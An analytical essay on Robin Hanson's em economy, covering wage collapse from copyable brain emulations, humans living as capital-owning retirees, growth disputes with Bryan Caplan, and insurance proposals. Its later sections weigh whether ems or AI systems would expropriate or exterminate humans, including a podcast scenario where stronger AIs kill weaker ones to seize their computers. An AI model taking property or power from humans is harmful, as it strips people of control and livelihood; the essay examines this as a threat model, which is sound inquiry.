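# Humans as Wealthy Retirees in Robin Hanson's Em Economy

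## The em economy and the place of humans in it

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy in which computer emulations of human brains, which he calls ems, do almost all the work. Biological humans cannot compete with them and can no longer earn wages. Hanson thinks humans might still live well, because they would start out owning the economy's capital and could live on the returns, much as retirees do today. This depends on humans owning enough and on ems respecting their ownership, and both premises presuppose an economy that works very differently from today's.

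### What an em is

An em is a working computer model of one particular person's brain. Hanson compares making one to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can study what the old program does and write an imitation, or she can write an emulator, a layer of software that makes the new machine behave like the old one. With an emulator, the old program runs whether or not anyone understands it. Doing the same for a brain would take three technologies, as Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*: cheap computers, scans of a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. It would not require a theory of how the brain as a whole produces thought, but none of the three technologies is good enough yet.

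An em would talk, work and remember as the original person does. In a talk that shares his book's title, *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that someone would have to convince a new em that it is the emulation, since the last thing it remembers is being the human. He also assumes that an operator can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower, but does not know how to edit what is inside, though the book allows a limited set of tweaks. He deliberately does not address whether an em is conscious or whether it is the same person as the original.

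### Copying and wages

Most of the economics of an em world follows from the fact that ems can be copied. Skilled workers are expensive today because they are scarce, and raising and training another one takes decades. A skilled em can be copied, fully trained, as soon as somebody supplies the hardware.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers a contract lawyer who is an "upload", Hanson's word at the time for an em. Suppose an investor offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to earn its own living and perhaps pay back a loan for its hardware. She agrees if she expects the copy to find such a life worth living at the going wage. As long as the wage stays above the least she will accept, she and the lenders have reason to make more copies, and each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down. Copying stops when the wage reaches her minimum. The outcome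 would be the same even if most ems refused to take part, because copies of the few most willing could fill the whole trade, provided those few did not collude. Hanson expects many rounds of copying to select for capable people who value life even when it is hard and who will work for very little.

In the book, Hanson estimates that once ems of about 1,000 different humans compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities. Economists call such a wage Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. Skill earns almost no premium, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else. Hanson therefore expects the em economy to employ more lawyers and fewer janitors, in a passage of the book that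 the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces at Econlib. This poverty need not be physically miserable, because ems do not go hungry and beautiful virtual surroundings cost very little.

An em's hardware costs less than a human's food and shelter, so the going wage is, as Hanson tells his audience, "well below your subsistence level". No ban is needed to keep humans out of work, because a human who took a job at em pay would starve on it.

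Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, raised the natural objection that people and machines might continue to complement each other. Hanson answered that machines very unlike people leave many tasks that people do better. Ems, he argued, are so like people that they are close substitutes, so if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them. That seems right if ems are cheap, though the 1994 essay allows that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers while ems lacked good bodies. Hanson's assumption of competitive markets with little regulation is more doubtful. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying and so keep wages up, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

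### Speed, growth and the length of the era

The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, over a very wide range. Hanson's typical em is the kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed and so experiences about six weeks in an hour and a thousand years in a calendar year. Ems, like humans, would retire. After perhaps a century of experience, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and the em retires to a slower, cheaper speed.

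Hanson expects the em economy to double in size about once a month, while the present world economy takes about fifteen years. One of his two arguments for this figure is historical. He estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of that kind would bring the doubling time down to a month or so, though three eras are a small sample to extrapolate from.

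The other route at least has a mechanism. Hanson explains in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a typical factory today produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy cannot double that quickly because factories need workers, and workers take decades to grow. If factories could make workers too, everything needed for growth could multiply as fast as factories can. The speed of em minds contributes little to this growth. A month feels like about 83 years to a kilo-em, so the em economy grows more slowly in a kilo-em's experience of time than today's economy does in a human's.

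Caplan, in another post at Econlib, denies that the world economy will ever double in a year, let alone a month. He blames political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, without naming a particular one. Hanson grants that energy or raw materials might run short eventually, but he expects plenty of room for growth before then. They disagree about whether every necessary input can be multiplied at factory speed, and neither man settles it. The speed at which human fortunes grow depends on the answer, but the fall in wages does not, since it requires only that copies multiply faster than the demand for their work.

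Hanson also infers from the pattern of past eras that the em era would last one or two calendar years, or twelve to twenty-four doublings of the economy at one a month. A kilo-em would experience it as one or two millennia. Something else would follow, but he says he does not know what.

### Humans at the margin

Kilo-ems react so fast that signal delays over ordinary distances hinder them. Two of them need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Ems therefore crowd into a few dense, hot cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while", as Hanson told Klein. He doesn't expect human lives there to change much.

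The book contains little more about those lives. Caplan estimates that about 2% of it concerns biological humans, and he thinks an author truly neutral on whether ems are people would have given humans about half. The 2% figure is a critic's rough guess, but it fits the table of contents, where humans have one section in one of thirty chapters.

In Hanson's summary, humans cannot earn wages, but they "might become like retirees today", whom other people rarely kill or rob. Humans' share of all wealth falls while the total they own rises fast. Ems feel grateful to humans but do not respect them, which he likens in the talk to how people now think of their ancestors. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, and would know that they were as elite as Nobel laureates or Olympic champions.

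Hanson's "might" is more cautious than the book's opening summary, which says that humans "live comfortably on the margins" of em society. When he discusses humans directly, he concedes that their marginal position makes their outcomes harder to predict. Humans would also be comfortable only on average. In the talk, he warns that people who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had acquired insurance or some sharing arrangement beforehand.

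### From the 1994 essay to the paperback

Hanson described comfortable human retirees more than twenty years before the book, in his 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*. He promised readers with well-spread investments that they "could stop working, yet get richer and richer." Their descendants would form "a rich but marginalized lineage". Much of the essay concerned the politics of the transition, such as whether voters would demand a ban on uploads and whether governments should tax them and compensate the losers. The book, published in June 2016, focuses on em society after its members have got used to it, because Hanson thinks settled periods are easier to predict than transitions. The 2018 paperback has 18% more text, including new sections on slavery and on what comes after ems, and 42% more citations.

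He presents all this as a forecast. He asks what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it", and he told Klein that he is "not advocating for this world". In the paperback's new preface, which he posted as *Age of Em Paperback*, he declines to say whether he loves or hates the em world, because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to suit. He is not entirely neutral, though, since in a late chapter he finds that the em world does well by utilitarian standards and recommends speeding up innovation in cell modelling, one of the technologies that would bring that world about.

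In the preface, Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his analysis will usefully inform the real future, meaning that something like ems will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that he is mostly right about what happens next. He reasons that if the world can use twenty books about the future, it can use one about a 5% scenario.

### Whether ems or AI software would come first

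Hanson assumes that when ems arrive, ordinary AI software will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, so em labour will be in high demand for a substantial period. He bases this partly on an informal survey, in which he asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human abilities their field had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which is the "2 to 4 centuries" he cites in his talks. He expected ems within roughly a century.

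A fast em economy would shorten the wait for AI. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculates that the economy would double twenty times in three centuries at present growth rates. If ems arrive after ten of those doublings, an em economy that doubles every month would complete the ten remaining before AI in ten months, which is consistent with an em era of a year or two.

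In late 2026 the ordering looks wrong, because labour that its owners can copy at will is arriving as AI software. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists rapidly growing AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's developments, but also AI's continuing struggle to run a business. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Jason Li and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Together, these agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today.

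Emulation has produced no comparable results. An undated explainer, *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, lists high-resolution scanning, the neuroscience to interpret the scans and perhaps the computing power as still missing, and cites researcher Anders Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 for the technology's arrival. Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that ems will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI) built from scratch. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

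Hanson has been slow to give up the idea that emulations will come first. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which dates from when GPT-3 was still a current example, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in *The Age of EM*, a talk that the Foresight Institute recorded.

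His more interesting defence is that ems need not come first. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, also on Overcoming Bias, he raises his 5% to an unconditional 80% chance that the book will be a useful guide. He argues that ems would run on the same hardware as AI software, and that the human brain integrates its abilities so well that software would need unrealistically large investments to match the brain at what it does best. Ems could then win back jobs that humans had already lost. He thinks the scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. His argument requires AI software to stay inferior across a wide range of mental work until ems are ready, which may take decades, and the progress of 2026 makes that hard to believe.

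Wages could also collapse without ems, if factories could cheaply produce some other close substitute for human workers. If AI came first, humans would retire into an economy whose workers had never been human. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson recommended preparing for that case in the same way, by holding a range of assets other than one's own labour.

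## How people without wages could still grow rich

Hanson's economic argument starts with humans owning everything on the day ems arrive: land, factories, power stations, patents, and the shares in every company, including those that make computers. In a passage of the book that Caplan reproduces in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson concludes that humans "as a group" could keep substantial wealth in the new era.

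Ems would make that property far more productive. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that rich countries pay about two thirds of income directly in wages. The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if capital is nearly useless without workers, each addition to it lowers the return on the rest and raises wages. But owners' incomes can outgrow wages indefinitely if capital can keep adding value however much of it exists. Ems would end the shortage of workers, so returns would hold up as capital accumulated.

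Hanson expects people who own real estate, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Rents in em cities would be too high for most humans to live there, but humans who own the land would benefit from those rents. In his talk, Hanson suggests buying land where such cities might appear.

Ems would have to pass on much of their pay to whoever owns the computers, power and cooling they run on, so human owners could grow rich even if wages take a larger share of world income in the em era, as Hanson expects in the book's chapter summaries. He estimates that em wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which means at least a quarter of their pay would go to these owners. When Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's critique at Econlib, asked what such an economy would produce, Hanson answered that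 it would mostly produce what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and structures. Human fortunes would therefore consist largely of claims on equipment that ems rent.

### Lending to ems

In his 1994 essay, Hanson describes lending as another source of income. A new copy would borrow the price of her hardware and repay the lender out of her wages. The lender and the copy might also share the risk, making the loan more like a joint investment. Most humans would take part indirectly, by owning shares in firms that lend.

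The loans would pay best at the beginning, before the growing number of copies pushed wages down. Eventually a lender would earn only the ordinary return on capital, although that return is very high in a fast-growing economy.

An em might borrow money and refuse to repay it. Hanson suggests that lenders could turn away every copy of a person if any one copy had defaulted on purpose, or could lend to the whole family of copies jointly. The law would have to allow both practices. Humans might instead own ems, but he doubts that this would add much to their income, because ems would earn little more than their upkeep.

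Hanson concludes that most people who never become ems would gain from the transition if a large enough part of em wages went to repaying loans and if people held roughly the same mix of assets, including shares in the lending firms. Their other income would then more than replace their lost wages. Good contract law might secure the repayments, but such similar holdings are much further from reality because most people own little besides their ability to work.

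### Why machines raise wages before they lower them

Since at least 1821, economists have considered whether machines could replace workers, and wages have mostly risen over that time. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explains this by comparing tasks to a landscape beside a rising sea. The dry land represents the tasks humans do best, and the water covers the tasks machines do best. As machines improve, the water rises and humans lose the tasks on the shore, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable because they complement what the machines do. Mass-produced cars cut the pay of saddle makers and stable hands in the 1920s, but they raised the pay of machinists and car designers.

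So far the gains have outweighed the losses. That might change if a small further improvement in machines automated a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expects ems to cause this, because an em can do most tasks about as well as a human.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the idea into a standard growth model. Output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

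Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Labour includes humans and any machines intelligent enough to replace them, such as ems. At first these machines cost more than their work is worth, so nobody buys them. During this period the human wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, and it rises as better computers and more capital raise output. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a machine worker costs no more than a human one. After that, investors buy more machine workers whenever the wage is above the machines' cost, which pushes the wage down to that cost. The wage then falls with the price of computers, however fast output grows.

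Hanson deliberately uses cautious numbers. He sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for computers, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Before machines replace workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, labour also gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and it matters far more to output than ordinary computers, so growth rises to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months. In two years at these rates, the wage would halve and total output would grow to about two and a half times its starting level.

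Workers might get little warning. In a version of the model where machines take over jobs gradually, Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years. This assumes that the human advantage over computers varies by at most a factor of three across those jobs, and that output per human grows by 22% a year.

Humans could still earn wages in the model, because some customers may want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status. If such work keeps the exponent on human labour at 0.05 instead of letting it fall to zero, human wages keep rising with output, and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

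Hanson shows that human incomes could rise fast even as wages fall, provided that humans keep a constant fraction of all capital. This doesn't prove that humans would get rich, because he assumes the constant fraction, and he had abandoned that assumption by the time of the book.

### A growing total and a shrinking share

In the book, Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink even as the total grows, since humans would invest less well than ems and spend more of their returns. As a purely illustrative example, suppose that humans own the whole economy at the start and that it doubles every month, while human holdings double only every six weeks or so. In a year, the economy doubles twelve times and grows 4,096-fold, while human holdings double eight times and grow 256-fold. Humans are then 256 times as rich as they were but own only 6.25% of the economy, and ems own the rest.

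A fortune that has grown 256-fold would not buy 256 times as much of everything. Em factories could make many more computers and perhaps houses, but they could not make more seaside land, and other humans whose fortunes had grown as much would be bidding for it.

Caplan denies that the human share of wealth would fall. "Humans own ems, ems own nothing," he writes, so humans hold 100% of the wealth however badly they invest it. Hanson objects in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that this requires every em to remain an absolute slave forever. Their disagreement matters more for the human share than for the total. Because em wages would be close to upkeep, owning ems would add little to human income in any one month, but it would prevent ems from saving and gradually becoming the main owners of wealth.

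### People who own nothing

Someone who starts with no assets gets nothing from a 256-fold gain. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says only that humans would get rich "collectively". In the book, he says that assets, private charity, government transfers or skill at stealing could keep an individual without wages from starving.

Hanson allows that some people could earn a wage by serving other humans, and this might matter more than he suggests. If human owners became hundreds of times richer, and even a few of them wanted human nurses, teachers or waiters, those jobs could pay well. No one knows how many such jobs there would be, and they would depend entirely on the tastes of the rich.

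Hanson's oldest advice is to diversify by holding assets such as mutual funds and real estate. In 1994 he proposed that people also sell fractions of their future wages. A young worker might sell a tenth of her future wages and put the money into a fund. If wages then collapsed, the buyer would bear the loss on that tenth. The worker would have to sell early, because the price of future wages would drop as soon as investors expected ems. Hanson also worries that tax laws push households to put too much of their wealth into a single house. He fears that people who could diversify may not bother, and may later demand that politicians rescue them.

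Even a diversified investor might own the wrong assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) warns that owning most of today's capital does not guarantee owning tomorrow's, which may consist of AI systems, computing power or forms of property that nobody can yet predict. Investors may also be unable to buy a share of everything, which is the obvious protection for those who think the aristocrats of the industrial age lost their position by failing to invest in new industries. Hanson expects the em economy to favour private firms, and he expects "clans", groups of copies of one person, to become units of finance. A human with an index fund of public companies would miss much of the growth in these private firms and clans.

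Hanson's most detailed proposal, in *Robots took most jobs insurance*, is a form of insurance. It starts with a precise definition of the disaster it covers, for example that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A financial firm then splits a broad portfolio of stocks, bonds and real estate into two claims. One becomes the portfolio if the disaster happens by the date, and the other becomes the portfolio if it does not. Together the claims are always worth as much as the portfolio, so the firm takes no risk by splitting it. Workers buy the claim that pays out in the disaster. Investors who think the disaster unlikely buy the other claim at a discount, and they earn a higher return if they are right. Workers could sell their claims early, once the disaster looked likely, and they would switch to claims with a later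 date as the original date approached.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. If the disaster happened, the worker would receive $30,000, which replaces only one year of the wages she had permanently lost. If the policy had a strict trigger, workers ruined by a slower collapse would receive nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse, and Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less bad society gets. He admits that he hasn't yet persuaded anyone to pursue the idea, and that regulations may prevent firms from selling such claims to workers.

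Governments could also tax the winners. Hanson's 1994 essay treats a tax on ems as a second-best option that would slow the growth of total wealth, though less than a ban on ems would. He notes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. In the book he points to redistribution among humans, which could not discourage them from working because almost none of them would work. It might still discourage saving, which is how humans would keep their share of wealth. Caplan sees no reason why humans would not tax ems too, and he expects such taxes to have the usual bad effects on incentives. Governments might not act in time. Hanson says in his talk that societies have sometimes made such arrangements in the past and sometimes not, and he expects the same mixture in future.

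### If growth is slower

Fast growth makes all of these remedies cheap, but Caplan calls Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month his "single craziest claim". Hanson argues for it partly by noting that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could still copy itself in five weeks. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks stand between a self-copying printer and a self-copying economy. He thinks zoning rules alone might be enough to prevent such fast growth, and that natural resources and suitable locations would also run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

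Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both jumps, but people overcame them. A city or nation that removed the obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world, which gives each a strong incentive to try. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that each earlier jump took less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

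Caplan replies at Econlib that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He puts the chance that ems would lead to it at one in a million at most. That estimate is far too confident, since he doesn't measure any of the bottlenecks. Still, he has a point about the precedents. They show that growth can accelerate enormously, but neither required anyone to build mines, power stations and ports within weeks.

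Owners could grow rich even if the economy doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's cautious model, rather than every month. The speed of growth matters much more to people with small savings. The table estimates, for illustration, how much a person would need to live on returns alone if investments earned exactly the economy's growth rate.

| The economy doubles every | Savings needed to live on the returns |
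|---|---|
| month (Hanson's book) | about 6 weeks of spending |
| 18 months (Hanson's early model) | about 2 years of spending |
| 7.5 years (twice today's growth rate) | about 11 years of spending |
| 15 years (today's growth rate) | about 22 years of spending |

If the economy doubled every month, almost anyone with modest savings could retire. If the growth rate only doubled, most people without wages would use up their savings, and insurance that permanently replaced a $30,000 wage would cost more than $3,000 a year instead of $300. But the bottlenecks that slowed growth might also limit the supply of em hardware, in which case humans would earn wages for longer.

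### Marginalized or in charge

Hanson's book compares humans in the em era to the foragers and subsistence farmers whom industry has "marginalized". Caplan finds the word bizarre. He argues that if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, even if they never ran a company. They would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He thinks ems would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

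Hanson partly concedes the point. He says he chose the word because his audiences complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could "for a while" own most of the em world and direct its spare resources. Caplan thinks the complaint is silly, and asks whether anyone should pity the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling the cars themselves.

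His comparison works only while humans are majority shareholders, and in the illustrative calculation above, they own about 6% after a year. Owners also don't always control what they own. When another of Caplan's readers suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson told him to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today. The ems' speed would weaken human control further, since a kilo-em manager would experience a thousand years between annual shareholders' meetings. Woolsey wondered why human owners would let the economy be devoted to multiplying ems at all. In Hanson's scenario, no one makes that decision for the whole economy, and each investor finances a few more copies because doing so is profitable.

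Hanson and Caplan nearly agreed in a conversation that Caplan describes in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. In Hanson's version, the tiny fraction of future "humans" who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most of our recognizable descendants would live near subsistence. Caplan's slogan for this was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that a growing population adds to knowledge and so to wealth. Caplan, who doubts that robots can be conscious, considers this a splendid future for mankind. Hanson sees the rich humans as a small and unusual minority because he counts the ems among our descendants.

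## Why ems might respect human property

Ems would outnumber humans, think much faster than they do and run most of what humans own. They could probably take it all if they chose to. Hanson gives his reasons for expecting restraint in one passage of the book, which Caplan reproduces at Econlib. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Humans as a group could still own a great deal once they stop working.
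2. Retirees today also live on what they own, and the rest of society does not kill them and take it.
3. People hold back partly because such an attack would endanger the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on.
4. They also hold back because they have many direct social ties to retirees.
5. Ems may have both reasons too, if they rely on the same systems as humans, or on closely interlinked ones, and if they keep many direct social ties to humans.
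6. Ems may therefore be reluctant to rob or exterminate humans.

The conclusion depends on the two conditions in the fifth step. Ems who kept their money in separate banks, under separate courts, could ruin humans without endangering themselves, and ems who knew no humans might not mind doing it. Hanson describes what might follow if the conditions held, but doesn't promise that they will. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he tells Caplan that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he can offer few guarantees.

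Retirees today have other protections that the passage leaves out, since they vote and many workers hope to inherit from them. In Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, Hanson recounts speaking to about 70 retired people. Many of them thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their property, or from invading Mexico. He thinks they overlooked the economic reasons. Humans in the em era would have to rely more on those reasons, because they would be few, distant and strange to most ems.

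### Short people and tall people

Hanson had worked out most of this argument by 1994. In his essay on uploads, he asks what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other property by force. He compares this to short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people. Many groups could take over a society if their members could coordinate, but they rarely try. Short people have close friends who are tall. They also know that if they kill the tall people tonight, blond people might be killed next week, and nobody can tell where it would end.

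The example makes peace between ems and humans look easier than it would be. Unlike retired humans, tall people work, so short people would be killing their own colleagues, doctors and customers. Height also varies by degrees, often within a family, so the plotters would struggle even to decide whom to include. Ems and humans would be easy to tell apart, and a reader of *Retiring Humans* objected that robots would have this clear difference to organize around.

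Hanson acknowledges in the essay that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. Neighbouring nations have gone to war, and ethnic minorities and slaves have rebelled. Ems living in their own cities and humans living elsewhere would be more like neighbouring nations than like short and tall people in one town.

### Choosing a country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson emphasizes law over shared values. When he asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones without values of their own. Two dozen experts at a workshop were mostly willing to accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He argued that someone forced to move abroad would look for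 a place where people valued her skills, sold good things cheaply and limited predation, rather than a nation of short and sickly people or one chosen by its answers to a survey of values. A retiree would care less about the market for her skills but would still want friends, low prices and safety.

Humans living among far more capable robots would be like retirees choosing where to live. They would have few skills to offer, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could have "a long and prosperous future" if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. That condition is demanding, because robots might have excellent law for each other and much worse law for humans, as slave-owning societies had for slaves. If the same law covered both, a court that let robots take a human's land would make every robot's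 title to its own property less certain.

Retirees can leave a country that treats them badly, though, so countries that want their money have a reason to treat them well. Humans who had lost their protection under em law would have nowhere to go. One reader of Hanson's post added that the law must also prevent anyone from centralizing power, but Hanson says little in the post about how it could.

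### Ems do not expect to become human

Workers protect retirees partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Hanson concedes that ems don't expect to become human, but he answers that "em retirees are vulnerable in similar ways to humans".

This argument has some merit, since every em that lasts long enough must itself retire. In Overcoming Bias' *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson describes slow retirees as having less awareness, wealth, status and influence than working ems, and as slower to speak or coordinate with anyone. Working ems may come to see them as ghosts, who make poor allies and are usually best ignored. Slow retirees and humans both experience so little time in each calendar year that, as Hanson says in his chapter summaries, instability in em civilization limits how long they can expect to live. He told Klein that both groups would "care greatly" about what comes after the em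 era.

Working ems who want a safe retirement need rules that protect slow, weak owners who no longer work. If those rules apply to all owners, they protect humans too.

But ems could write narrower rules that protect only retired ems. They might not even need rules, because Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families. A retired em could look to younger copies of itself for protection, but a human who was never copied has no clan. Retired ems would also be cheap to keep, since a kilo-em that retires to human speed needs only about a thousandth of the hardware it used at work, and it could run far slower than that. Ems could honour these small claims while still wanting humans' much larger fortunes. Most ems would never retire, because they are temporary copies that end after a short task. They might still care about the copies that live on, since Hanson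 expects ems to see such an ending as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

Clans could also weaken ems' fear that their own property would be taken next. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolution would favour groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He warned that such well-coordinated groups could increase the risk of overriding human values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes him to mean that emulation would quickly lead to one or a few such groups. A single group that controlled the world would have nobody to fear, but if hundreds of clans remained rivals, they would fear one another. Hanson expects large clans to discriminate against less common ones and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate much of em politics. A small clan would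 then have good reason to object when a coalition started taking property from humans.

### AIs that expect to become obsolete

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar argument about AI systems in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), which cites Hanson's 2009 post. He wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, because they would then have something to lose in a revolution. Humans could be "pure rentiers" who do no work. Daniel Filan questioned him about the argument in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP.

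Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to do the same. He gives the example of Alaskans, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to make taking it legal, and they would easily win a war. He argues that they refrain mainly because a seizure would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing.

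Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The First World War and the civil war caused some of that collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from peasants and businesses that were producing things, so their failure is much weaker evidence about the effects of robbing people who produce nothing.

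Filan argues on the podcast that property rights are useful because they help productive people coordinate and invest. If humans produce nothing, he objects, there is an obvious line between the useful and the useless, so AIs can exclude everyone who is useless without making the useful feel threatened.

Assadi replies that the useful AIs will not always be useful. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing capability. The A systems still have jobs when humans have none, but better systems will eventually replace them, and they will then own property without working, just as humans do. A rule that the useless forfeit their property is therefore bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point". The argument requires AI progress to continue after humans are obsolete. Filan finds this plausible, though he thinks the improvements might eventually run out.

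Filan and Assadi also discussed AIs so good that nothing would ever replace them. Filan supposed that these did 60% of the work, weaker AIs did 40% and humans did none. Assadi thought that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answered that the best AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for humans. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs might always suit small, cheap models. Neither could say how hard it would be to protect the computers.

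Assadi's reply applies better to Hanson's ems than to AIs. Filan pointed out that engineers might design AIs to be easy to upgrade, so an AI could stay useful indefinitely. Ems cannot avoid retirement that way because nobody can do more than tweak them. But the reply only addresses a rule that allows taking property from those who are no longer useful. Ems could instead adopt a rule that allows taking it only from humans, which would not threaten obsolete ems.

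Assadi doubts that AIs and humans would naturally divide into two separate groups, since mixed groups might have more in common. He also denies that a huge gap in ability leads to robbery. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it leaves him alone. But the ice cream seller lives under a government stronger than Amazon, and ems would probably run any government that could protect humans from ems.

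### What conquerors have taken

Powerful groups have often met weaker ones with no such government above them both, and Assadi argues that the conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule and lost them only in 1948. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. The Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until the nobleman Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. This last case supports Filan's argument as much as Assadi's, because the Mongols spared the Chinese for what they would continue to produce.

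The removal of the Cherokees is harder to reconcile with Hanson's hope. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would require perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the US government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and sent them to Oklahoma.

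Assadi thinks removing the Cherokees was irrational even for the Americans, because it taught other tribes not to trust their promises and made later wars more costly. He may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land, even though they had treaties and had copied American institutions, which is close to the integration Hanson asks for. Even if robbing humans would be unwise, that protects them only if the ems in power act wisely. Filan drew the further lesson that property rights are hard to restore once someone breaks them. Assadi hopes AIs would police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

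Assadi thinks Tasmania is the one case where total expropriation was clearly in the conquerors' interest. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. European settlers arrived around 1800 and found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians in a scattered colonial war and removed most of the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out. A population descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters survives.

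Assadi stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Humans and the first ems would share one, because those ems would remember having bank accounts and signing leases, and they would start work under human law. In that respect, humans would be in a better position than the Tasmanians were.

### What depends on human minds

Much of Hanson's argument would apply to any mind. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he extends it to AIs that could want to revolt. The fear of being next requires many agents who own property, plan ahead and cannot coordinate perfectly, but they don't have to like humans or resemble them. Assadi adds that having a human mind does not guarantee respect for property. Hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, ostracize or sometimes murder one who refuses. On this view,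 people respect property because large economies need it, and an em economy would need it too.

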